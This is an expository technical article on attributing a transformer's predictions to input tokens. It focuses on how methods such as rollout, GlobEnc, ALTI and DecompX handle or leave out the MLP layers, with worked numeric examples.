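# Carrying token contributions through the MLPs of a transformer

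## Token contributions and the obstacle posed by MLPs

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors, updates those vectors layer by layer, and then uses them to predict the next word or a label. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Token attribution is the task of working out how much each input token contributed to a particular prediction.

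One family of attribution methods writes each of a network's internal vectors as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and carries the parts through the network along the same path as the whole vector. This works for most of a transformer, because most of its operations are linear once a few numbers are held fixed. The exception is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), a two-layer nonlinear network in every transformer layer. There is no unique way to divide an MLP's output among the tokens. This is a large gap, since MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a typical layer, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

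Much of the early work used models the size of BERT, a text encoder whose base version has roughly 110 million parameters. More recent studies apply the same scheme to far larger models, such as the Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

### The components of a transformer

The first step is the embedding. The model looks up a vector for each token $t_i$ and, in the classic design, adds a vector for its position $i$:

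$$x_i^{0} = e(t_i) + p(i).$$

Each layer has two sublayers, attention and the MLP, and each sublayer adds its output to its input vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha^h_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, and the sublayer adds up the vectors at all positions according to those weights:

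$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h x_j + b, \qquad \alpha^h_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W^h_Q x_i)^\top (W^h_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $W^h$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $W^h_Q$ and $W^h_K$ produce its queries and keys, which have dimension $d_h$. Because of the softmax, the weights are positive and sum to one for each $i$.

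The MLP works on one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = W_2\, g(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. The number that the neuron receives, before the activation function $g$ acts on it, is its pre-activation. In BERT and GPT-2 the activation function is the Gaussian error linear unit, or GELU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as

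$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below $z$. For large positive $z$ the function is close to $z$, and for large negative $z$ it is close to zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$, before it climbs. The older ReLU is simply $\max(0, z)$.

Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable scale. It subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

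$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

BERT normalises after each sublayer, so the new vector is $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$, where $f$ is attention or the MLP. Most later models normalise each sublayer's input instead, which gives $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ and keeps the residual stream a plain sum. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization (2025)* describes this as a prevalent choice and reports that modern transformers have moved away from BERT's arrangement. A newer arrangement, peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of the sublayer.

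### Contribution vectors and completeness

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build their attribution method on that fact. Token attribution needs a different sum. It asks for one part per input token, whichever components the information passed through on the way:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k} + b_i.$$

The contribution vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of the vector at position $i$ attributed to input token $k$. The term $b_i$ is the part that comes from the model's bias parameters, though some methods divide this part among the tokens too. At the embedding layer, the vector at each position is attributed entirely to the token there, so all other contribution vectors start at zero.

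Attention carries this sum forward without difficulty, provided that the weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$ keep the values they had in the actual forward pass. Substituting the sum into the attention formula and changing the order of summation gives, apart from biases,

$$\sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij} W^h \sum_k x_{j \leftarrow k} \;=\; \sum_k \Big( \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij} W^h x_{j \leftarrow k} \Big).$$

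The bracket on the right is token $k$'s new part. It doesn't depend on any other token's part, so the arithmetic alone determines the division. The residual connection is just as simple, because it adds each token's old part to its new one.

Take two tokens, A and B, with embeddings $a$ and $b$, and a single head whose matrix $W$ is the identity. Suppose the weights at position B are 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. After attention and the residual connection, the vector at position B is $0.6a + 1.4b$, so token A's contribution vector there is $0.6a$ and token B's is $1.4b$.

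The attention weights do depend on the input, but Elhage and colleagues justify freezing them with a thought experiment. One runs the model twice, recording the attention patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second. If the model has only attention layers and layer normalisation is ignored, the second run is a linear function of the tokens. However, freezing the patterns leaves a token's effect on where attention goes out of its contribution. Chen and colleagues try to recover some of this effect by also tracing the queries and keys, but most researchers who work on contribution vectors accept the omission.

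Layer normalisation requires freezing one more quantity, the standard deviation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part can have its own mean subtracted. The standard deviation doesn't split this way, so Kobayashi and colleagues divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the mean and rescales by a single number, which Hong and colleagues treat the same way.

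A division of a vector or score into parts is complete if the parts, together with any separate bias part, add up exactly to the original. Completeness is a useful check that nothing is missing or counted twice, but it does not by itself determine the division, because moving any vector from token A's part to token B's leaves the total unchanged. For attention with frozen weights, the linear formula determines each token's part, but an MLP has no such formula.

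### How an MLP changes the balance between tokens

An MLP acts on each position separately, but it still affects the balance between tokens because its input is already a mixture of their contributions. In the example, the MLP at position B receives the vector $0.6a + 1.4b$, and each neuron responds to some directions in that vector and not to others.

One neuron at that position might respond only to the direction of $a$, with a pre-activation of 2, and another only to the direction of $b$, with a pre-activation of −2. Their outputs would be GELU(2) = 1.954 and GELU(−2) = −0.046. If the two neurons write vectors of equal length into the residual stream, almost everything they write comes from token A, even though token B made up more of the input. The MLP has then increased token A's share of the mixture without moving any information between positions.

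Kobayashi and colleagues make the same point with a sketch of a vector built from five tokens, in which the third token's part is the longest before the MLP and the fifth token's part is the longest after it. The sketch shows only that this is possible. Measuring how far trained models behave this way requires first deciding how to divide the output of neurons that receive input from several tokens at once.

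### Why the parts cannot pass through the activation function

Those mixed neurons are where the difficulty lies. Up to the pre-activation everything is still linear: if $w$ is the neuron's row of $W_1$, token $k$ supplies $w \cdot x_{i \leftarrow k}$, and the pre-activation is the sum of these numbers plus a bias. The second matrix $W_2$ is linear too. Only the activation function stands between them, and in general

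$$g\Big(\sum_k z_k\Big) \neq \sum_k g(z_k).$$

Suppose that a GELU neuron with no bias receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B. Its pre-activation is 1 and its output is GELU(1) = 0.841. Applying GELU to each input separately does not correctly divide this output between the tokens, because it gives 1.954 for A and −0.159 for B, which add up to 1.796, more than twice the neuron's output.

ReLU has the same problem, and GELU has it even when both inputs are positive. Given the same two inputs, a ReLU neuron outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each input separately and adding the results gives 2. ReLU is additive for inputs of 2 and 1 because it is a straight line above zero. GELU curves there, so GELU(3) is 2.996 while GELU(2) + GELU(1) is 2.796.

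For the neuron in the example, completeness requires only that the shares of A and B add up to 0.841, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy that. One rule might give A more than the whole output and B a negative share, because B pushed the pre-activation down. Another might require both shares to be positive, and a third might assign part of the output to neither token. Researchers have proposed several rules along these lines.

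Recent models add a complication. Many of them replace the plain activation with SwiGLU, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation (2026)* presents as the activation of modern architectures. With the matrices written on the left and biases left out, it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_D\big(\sigma(W_G x) \odot W_U x\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a curve much like GELU. Each neuron now has two inputs, a gate and a value, and multiplies them after applying $\sigma$ to the gate. Both are mixtures of tokens. Even if $\sigma$ were a straight line, the product would contain terms in which A supplied the gate and B supplied the value, and such a term belongs to neither token alone.

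### One layer or the whole model

"Token contribution" can mean how much a layer's input at one position contributed to its output at another, or how much an original token contributed to the model's prediction. An attention map for one layer measures the first, with entry $(i, j)$ giving how strongly the input at position $j$ contributed to the output at position $i$. The simplest version uses the attention weights themselves. Kobayashi and colleagues instead use the lengths of the transformed vectors, which also take account of the value and output matrices. In either case, the input at position $j$ of a late layer is a mixture of everything that has arrived at that position, not just token $j$. Attributing a prediction to the original tokens therefore requires tracing the mixing through all the layers.

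The best-known shortcut for doing so is rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced. They average the attention weights of a layer over its heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$, mix in the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results from the first layer to the last:

$$R = \tilde A_L \tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I).$$

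The product sums over every path from an input token to an output position, with each path weighted by the product of its steps.

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention and rollout with a blanking test, which replaces one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and records the change in the probability of the correct class. In the last layer of a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the blanking scores and rollout had 0.71. The improvement was much smaller in a more realistic model, a compressed, pre-trained BERT fine-tuned for sentiment. There, the rank correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout will favour the first tokens of the input in models where each position attends only to earlier ones.

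In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note that rollout omits the value and output projections, normalisation and the MLPs, and they decline to read it as a faithful attribution of the complete model. GlobEnc and ALTI, both from 2022, included some of what rollout omits by replacing the raw attention weights with scores computed from each layer's transformed vectors, but they still reduced each vector to a single number before multiplying across layers.

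The example of tokens A and B shows what that reduction costs. Let $a$ and $b$ have length one and stand at right angles, and let position A attend only to itself, so that after the first layer it holds $2a$ while position B holds $0.6a + 1.4b$. In the second layer, suppose position B puts weight 0.5 on each position, and the head's matrix is minus the identity, so that it subtracts what it reads. This is an extreme case, but Elhage and colleagues did find heads that may serve to delete information from the residual stream. The new vector at position B is

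$$(0.6a + 1.4b) - 0.5\,(2a) - 0.5\,(0.6a + 1.4b) = -0.7a + 0.7b.$$

| Method | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Rollout of vector lengths, each row scaled to sum to one | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Contribution vectors | $-0.7a$ | $0.7b$ |

Rollout of the attention weights comes near the right proportions here, but only by luck. It would give the same figures if the head added what it read, in which case the vector would be $1.9a + 2.1b$ and rollout would be exactly right. Rollout of the lengths does worse because token A reaches position B by two routes, one carrying $0.3a$ and the other $-a$. These partly cancel as vectors, but their lengths add. Neither version shows that A's final part points in the opposite direction to its embedding.

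Each row of a rollout matrix sums to one, and the rows of a product of such matrices can never differ more than those of its first factor. Biccari and colleagues measure this spread as half the largest total difference between any two rows. In the example, it falls from 0.7 after one layer to 0.525 after two. In the transformers they trained to predict age from tables of metabolic and clinical measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth, so rollout assigned increasingly similar input contributions to every output position. The spread is not guaranteed to shrink to zero, and Biccari and colleagues did not test language models.

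There is also direct evidence that carrying the vectors is better than multiplying numbers. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) added MLPs to GlobEnc and removed the classification head from their own method, so the main remaining difference was whether contribution vectors or single numbers passed between layers. They then masked the tokens each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. It fell further with the vectors, and the vectors still did better than GlobEnc when the researchers left out MLPs and biases. The test used BERT-base, and it is evidence about the ranking of tokens more than the exact size of their shares.

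Token $k$ contributes $w \cdot x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to a neuron, and this value can't be determined from the length of $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ alone. For example, two vectors of equal length may contribute 2 and −1. A method that keeps only lengths can still include an MLP in the map of a single layer, where the vectors are available, but it cannot calculate what each original token contributed to a neuron in higher layers.

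## The view that MLPs can be left out

One response to this difficulty is to leave the MLPs out, as several methods from 2021 and 2022 do and some current work still does. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early transformer versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also skipped the MLPs. That method passes a prediction's score backwards through the network rather than computing contribution vectors.

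### Reasons for leaving them out

MLPs don't move information between positions, so only attention can carry a token's information to another position. A map of attention's effects might therefore seem enough to show which positions a model drew on.

The residual connection also bypasses the MLP, so the layer's output still includes all the contribution vectors that entered the MLP. A method that follows only this connection misses what the MLP adds but keeps those vectors.

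Leaving out the MLP also appears to avoid an arbitrary choice of rule for dividing its output. Two researchers who pick different rules will get different attributions from the same model and text. A narrower attribution that doesn't depend on this choice could be easier to defend.

### Methods that follow attention and the bypass

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, divide the output of BERT's attention block into token contributions. The block consists of attention, the residual connection around it and the layer normalisation that follows, so the method does not cover the MLP. The contributions and a bias term add up exactly to the block's output.

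They used it to measure how much of each output vector comes from other positions. Their context-mixing ratio is the length of the combined contribution from other positions, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own part. In BERT-base, on Wikipedia text, the ratio averaged 18.8%. It would have been 97.1% based on attention weights alone, and 48.6% under rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection.

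This fits the picture of a residual stream that changes only a little at each step, but the figure concerns the residual connection around attention, not how much the MLP changes the vector. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward networks to future work and did not argue that they were unimportant. Their 2023 finding that the components around an MLP tend to cancel its effect on the attention map is a better argument for leaving MLPs out.

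Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, went on to the end of the layer. If $z_i$ is the output of BERT's attention block, the layer's final output is $\mathrm{LN}(z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i))$. GlobEnc includes the second residual connection and the second normalisation, but drops the MLP's output because its activation function is nonlinear. The part of the output that comes from position $j$ is then

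$$\tilde x_{i \leftarrow j} \approx \frac{z_{i \leftarrow j} - m(z_{i \leftarrow j})}{s\big(z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i)\big)} \odot \gamma.$$

The MLP affects the parts only through the standard deviation $s$. Every part at the position is divided by the same $s$, so the MLP can make all of them longer or shorter but can't change the proportions between them. GlobEnc then takes the length of each part and combines the layers by rollout.

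Modarressi and colleagues tested the method by comparing its token rankings with those from gradient saliency, which multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the class score and takes the length of the result. The gradient passes through the MLPs, so close agreement would suggest that a method can rank tokens fairly well without them. The table gives the average rank correlations for BERT-base fine-tuned to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) or detect hate speech (HateXplain).

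| Parts of the layer included | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Lengths of the attention vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same, with the first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

GlobEnc's correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 with gradient saliency support leaving out the MLPs, but the support is limited. Gradient saliency is another attribution method, not a record of what the model used, and a rank correlation doesn't test the size of each token's share.

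The fourth row, where the 2021 analysis stopped, shows the risk of including only some of a layer's components. Adding one component removed the agreement, and adding the next restored it. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalisations have extreme learned scales in certain dimensions, in opposite directions, and they suspect that these partly cancel. Because components can compensate for one another, a method that includes more of them isn't automatically more accurate, and we can't assume that leaving one out does little harm. The MLP sits between those two normalisations, and the same group added it a year later in DecompX.

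ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, stops after the attention block but scores the parts differently. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected that length ignores direction, and that a few very large entries can dominate it because it squares each entry. They instead measure how close each part lies to the whole output vector $y_i$, using the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

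$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - y_{i \leftarrow j}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - y_{i \leftarrow k}\|_1\big)}.$$

A part gets a score of zero if it is further from $y_i$ than the zero vector is. The scores in each row sum to one, and ALTI multiplies the score matrices across layers, as rollout does.

In the example of tokens A and B, suppose $a$ and $b$ lie along two coordinate axes. In the second layer, position B receives $-a$ from position A and keeps $0.3a + 0.7b$ of its own, which gives $-0.7a + 0.7b$. The two parts score 57% and 43% by length, but 50% each by L1 distance, because each is 1.0 away from the total. After multiplication through both layers, ALTI gives token A 0.65 and token B 0.35, while length gives 0.70 and 0.30. The true contribution vectors are equally long, so ALTI comes somewhat closer.

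ALTI also did well in tests. One test removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on SST-2, the fall was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.223 with the best gradient method. Adding the second normalisation, which had mattered so much in GlobEnc, made almost no difference to ALTI. ALTI leaves out the MLPs and still beat gradients that pass through them, but the methods differ in many other ways, and none of these comparisons adds an MLP to ALTI. The results are evidence for ALTI's way of scoring parts, but they don't show what MLPs would contribute.

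### MLPs as undivided components

A different approach keeps the MLP's output but gives it a line of its own. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, developed for models that predict the next word, starts from the word's logit, its score before the final softmax. The last vector in the residual stream is a sum, so the logit is a sum too. Apart from biases,

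$$\mathrm{logit}_w = \sum_l o^l \cdot U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T^l_j \cdot U_w + x^0 \cdot U_w.$$

Here $U_w$ is the output vector for word $w$, $o^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$ at the last position, $T^l_j$ is what attention in layer $l$ adds there from position $j$, and $x^0$ is the embedding at the last position.

The method then divides the attention terms among the input tokens. If $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$ is the ALTI share of token $s$ in the vector at position $j$ on entering layer $l$, the token's score is

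$$\sum_l \sum_j m^{l-1}_{j,s}\; T^l_j \cdot U_w.$$

ALTI-Logit's token scores leave out the MLP terms $o^l \cdot U_w$. Arras and colleagues point out that the scores add up to the logit only when these terms, which are not divided among the tokens, are included. Of the methods they compared, only ALTI-Logit did not pass attributions back through the MLPs.

The ALTI-Logit paper breaks the MLP terms down further, but by neuron rather than by token. One neuron, for example, raises the logits of singular verbs when the subject is singular. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the model predicts "has" from the position of "Impressionists", so the information that the subject is singular can reach such a neuron only through attention. But the neuron's effect on the logit stays in the MLP's term, and none of it is attributed to "report".

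In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) represent the model as a graph. In each layer, every position has one node for its vector after attention and another for its vector after the MLP. Two edges connect these nodes, one for the MLP's output and one for the residual connection. The attention edges come from the positions that attention reads. Each edge has an ALTI score, which measures how close its vector is to the whole vector at the node it enters. The algorithm starts from the final node and works downwards, keeping only edges that score above a threshold.

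In this graph, the MLP's importance is measured against that of the residual connection at the same position. MLP edges generally score higher than attention-head edges, which Ferrando and Voita attribute to each head being a small part of the attention block, while the MLP is kept whole. They also found that the last layer's MLP was highly important in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their results therefore justify treating each MLP as one unit, but don't support the idea that MLPs contribute little.

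Information Flow Routes doesn't divide the MLP's output among tokens either. The edges through and around the MLP both lead down to the same node. From there, the algorithm chooses attention edges by their closeness to the whole vector, regardless of which part the MLP responded to. Suppose the edge from token A's position scores 0.02 and the threshold is 0.04, a value Ferrando and Voita use for GPT-2. The algorithm drops the edge, even if the neurons that produced most of the MLP's output responded only to what came from A.

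### A current example: the diagonal matrix

The same view of MLPs appears in a 2026 method for making language models admit ignorance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use a statistical threshold to decide when a model should decline to answer. To estimate its confidence, they measure how strongly the MLPs, which they treat as the main store of factual knowledge, shaped the answer. Each layer gets an MLP contribution matrix:

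$$C_{\mathrm{MLP}}[t,t] = \mathrm{prox}(e_t, m_t), \qquad C_{\mathrm{MLP}}[t,s] = 0 \ \text{ for } s \neq t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the MLP's output at position $t$, $e_t$ is the vector after the layer adds that output, and $\mathrm{prox}$ is the ALTI score. Xu and colleagues set the other entries to zero because tokens do not interact in MLPs.

At the last position $T$, the diagonal entry counts directly. MLPs at earlier positions count through the next layer's attention, as

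$$\sum_{s<T} C^{l}_{\mathrm{MLP}}[s,s]\; C^{l+1}_{\mathrm{Attn}}[T,s].$$

The zeros do little harm for this purpose, because the method needs only the amount the MLPs wrote, not the words that prompted it. Combined with two further geometric signals, the method averaged 75% accuracy over six datasets on the questions where it did not abstain. That result tests the confidence estimate and is not evidence that the matrix would work as a token attribution.

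### What omission costs

The first cost is completeness. In GlobEnc, the parts and biases add up to the layer's output minus the vector

$$\frac{\mathrm{MLP}(z_i) - m(\mathrm{MLP}(z_i))}{s\big(z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i)\big)} \odot \gamma,$$

which belongs to no token and to no bias term. The gap is easy to overlook once a method has turned vectors into shares. ALTI's scores sum to one in every row by construction, and would do so however much the MLP had written. ALTI-Logit is more open about it, because its MLP terms show exactly how much of the logit no token has received.

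The second problem is that the zeros in the diagonal matrix are correct for positions but not for tokens. In the earlier example of two neurons at position B, almost all of the output came from the neuron that responded to token A. The diagonal entry for B records that the MLP wrote something large there, but not that token A supplied the input for nearly all of it.

This also undermines the claim that leaving out the MLP avoids an arbitrary choice. By ALTI's scores, the vector that those neurons read, $0.6a + 1.4b$, is 30% token A and 70% token B. If a method leaves out the MLP, the next layer starts from the same percentages, although the vector it reads now includes the MLP's output. The method effectively assigns 30% of that output to token A and 70% to token B, even though the neuron that produced almost all of it received its input from A alone. Carrying shares past an MLP unchanged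 therefore divides its output in the same proportions as its input.

ALTI-Logit applies this rule to only part of the MLPs' output. Its separate MLP terms cover only what the MLPs add directly to the logit at the last position. Attention in later layers also reads vectors that contain earlier MLP outputs, and ALTI-Logit divides what attention takes from these vectors among the tokens according to $m^{l-1}_{j,s}$, which comes from the attention blocks alone. Some of the MLPs' output therefore reaches the tokens' scores, in proportions calculated without regard to which tokens activated the neurons.

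## Proportional shares: how DecompX goes from input tokens to a predicted label

DecompX divides each MLP neuron's output among the tokens in proportion to their contributions to the neuron's input. Modarressi and colleagues presented the method in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. DecompX carries one contribution vector per token through every component of a BERT-style encoder and then through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative number for each possible label.

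DecompX first runs an ordinary forward pass to get the attention weights, the standard deviations for normalisation and the pre-activation of every neuron. It then sends the contribution vectors through the same layers with those values held fixed. Apart from the biases, every step is then linear, so one token's contribution never affects another's.

### Attention and the residual connection

The starting vector at each position combines embeddings for the word, its position and its text segment. DecompX doesn't separate them, so a token's contribution includes the effect of its position in the text.

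In each layer, attention gives token $k$ a new part at position $i$:

$$a_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h x_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

In the first layer, only the term with $j = k$ is non-zero. In later layers, token $k$'s part may be spread over many positions, and the sum over $j$ adds up what reaches position $i$ from all of them.

The residual connection then adds what was already at position $i$:

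$$y_{i \leftarrow k} = x_{i \leftarrow k} + a_{i \leftarrow k}.$$

In the running example, this gives $0.6a$ for token A and $1.4b$ for token B at position B.

### Layer normalisation with a frozen scale

BERT normalises the vector $y_i$ next. DecompX uses the division that Kobayashi and colleagues worked out in 2021, which they call the "distributive law" of layer normalisation:

$$u_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{y_{i \leftarrow k} - m(y_{i \leftarrow k})}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma.$$

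A small example shows why the parts have separate means but share one standard deviation. Suppose the parts of A and B have four entries each, every entry of $\gamma$ is one, and $\beta$ is zero.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | (5, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | (5, 3, 1, 3) |
| After subtracting each mean | (3, −1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, −2, 0) |
| After dividing by 1.41, the standard deviation of the whole | (2.12, −0.71, −0.71, −0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71, −0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) |

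The last entry in the table equals the layer normalisation of (5, 3, 1, 3). If we divided each part by its own standard deviation (1.73 for A and 1 for B), the parts would add up to (0.73, 0.42, −1.58, 0.42) instead.

DecompX freezes the standard deviation at 1.41, although both tokens helped determine it. Without B's part, the standard deviation would have been 1.73, and so would the first entry of the output. DecompX gives A 2.12 for that entry. This is A's share of the vector that the model actually computed, and it can differ from what A would have produced alone.

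The division leaves out each token's effect on the scale. A token can make the whole vector longer and so shrink every other token's part after normalisation, but DecompX doesn't count this effect in the token's contribution.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much a frozen scale matters in a related calculation. They calculated each attention head's contribution to the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 Small in two ways. The first method kept the final normalisation's scale fixed. The second subtracted the head's output from the last residual vector, applied the normalisation again and recorded the change in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two results was 49% of the average size of the true change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

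The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a constant in place of the standard deviation. This makes the operation linear, so the gap in the converted GPT-2 Small was zero. The largest model they converted, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost little accuracy in next-word prediction on most text.

This experiment concerned attention heads and a single normalisation, so the 49% doesn't estimate the error of DecompX, which follows tokens through two normalisations in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The experiment does show that a share calculated with a frozen scale can be far from the effect of removing something. Anyone who reads a DecompX score as a prediction of the effect of deleting a word should therefore expect errors from the frozen scale, even without considering the MLPs.

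### Dividing a neuron's output in proportion to its input

The normalised parts $u_{i \leftarrow k}$ enter the MLP, where token $k$ contributes $z_k = w \cdot u_{i \leftarrow k}$ to the pre-activation of a neuron with weights $w$. If we leave out the bias, the pre-activation is $z = \sum_k z_k$ and the neuron's output is $g(z)$.

DecompX draws a straight line from the origin to the point $(z, g(z))$ on the activation function's curve. The slope of this line is

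$$\theta = \frac{g(z)}{z},$$

and token $k$'s share of the output is $\theta z_k$. Every token's input to the neuron gets multiplied by the same slope. Written out, the share is

$$\theta z_k = g(z)\,\frac{z_k}{z},$$

which is the proportional rule: a token that supplied a given fraction of the pre-activation gets the same fraction of the output. The shares add up exactly to the output because

$$\sum_k \theta z_k = \theta \sum_k z_k = \theta z = g(z).$$

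In the running example, a GELU neuron receives 2 from token A and −1 from token B and outputs 0.841. The pre-activation is 1, so the slope is also 0.841. A's share is $2 \times 0.841 = 1.683$ and B's is $-1 \times 0.841 = -0.841$. A's share is twice the output because A contributed twice the pre-activation, and B's negative share brings the total back to 0.841.

Each neuron has its own slope. For GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$, the slope is $\Phi(z)$ and lies between 0 and 1. A neuron with a large positive pre-activation passes the parts on almost unchanged, while one with a large negative pre-activation reduces them to nearly zero. If the inputs from A and B had been 3 and −5, the slope would have been 0.023 and the shares 0.068 and −0.114. The neuron's output and both tokens' contributions would have been close to zero, even though the inputs were larger than before.

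The second matrix combines the shares from all the neurons. With the slopes at position $i$ collected in a vector $\theta_i$, the MLP's contribution from token $k$ is

$$v_{i \leftarrow k} = W_2\big(\theta_i \odot W_1 u_{i \leftarrow k}\big).$$

For a given text and position, the whole MLP therefore behaves like a single matrix, $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta_i)\,W_1$, acting on each token's part. The slopes change with the position and the text, so the matrix does too.

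Suppose that the neuron in the running example writes the vector $c$, and that a second neuron, which receives −2 from B and nothing from A, writes $d$. With normalisation left out, the parts at position B after the MLP and its residual connection are

$$\text{A: } 0.6a + 1.683c, \qquad \text{B: } 1.4b - 0.841c - 0.046d.$$

GlobEnc, which follows only the residual connection here, would have kept $0.6a$ and $1.4b$. DecompX also records that A increased the first neuron's activation, that B reduced it, and that the second neuron responded only to B.

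BERT then normalises the sum once more. DecompX divides this normalisation in the same way as the first, with the layer's second set of learned scales $\gamma'$:

$$x'_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{(u_{i \leftarrow k} + v_{i \leftarrow k}) - m(u_{i \leftarrow k} + v_{i \leftarrow k})}{s(u_i + v_i)} \odot \gamma'.$$

These vectors are the input to the next layer's attention, and the cycle repeats.

*FrugalPrompt* (2025), which uses DecompX's token attributions to shorten prompts for large language models, describes this treatment of the MLP as a linear approximation. That is correct for predicting how the neuron would respond to a different input, since the line and the activation curve generally differ away from $z$. But they meet at the actual pre-activation, so the shares sum exactly to the neuron's output. This completeness doesn't by itself show that these are the right shares, but integrated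 gradients and a backward relevance rule, which start from different premises, give the same shares for a single neuron.

### What the rule assumes about the activation function

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and is monotonic, meaning that its output never falls as its input rises.

Without the first assumption, the slope could become very large when the tokens' contributions nearly cancel. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, for example, equals 0.5 at zero. If a neuron with this activation received 1 from A and −0.99 from B, its pre-activation would be 0.01 and its output 0.5025, so the slope would be about 50. A's share would be roughly 50.25 and B's roughly −49.75, although the output is only about 0.5. GELU and ReLU both pass through the origin, so their slopes stay between 0 and 1 however closely the inputs cancel.

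Together, the two assumptions also ensure that a token that raised the pre-activation can't get a negative share. If a function passes through the origin and never decreases, its output never has the opposite sign to its input, so the slope is never negative.

GELU satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because it dips below zero. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but ignore it because the values in that region are small. The slope there is also limited. According to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), GELU's derivative never falls below −0.128, while its maximum is 1.128.

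The breach doesn't affect the sum of the shares, and it doesn't reverse any signs, because $\Phi(z)$ is positive everywhere. But it can give a negative share to an input that raised the neuron's output. Suppose that A and B each supply −1 to a neuron. The proportional rule gives each of them half of GELU(−2), or −0.023. With A's input alone, the output would have been GELU(−1), or −0.159, so adding B's input raised it by 0.113. These amounts are small for a single neuron, but BERT-base has 3,072 neurons in every MLP, and a bound on one neuron's error doesn't determine how the errors combine.

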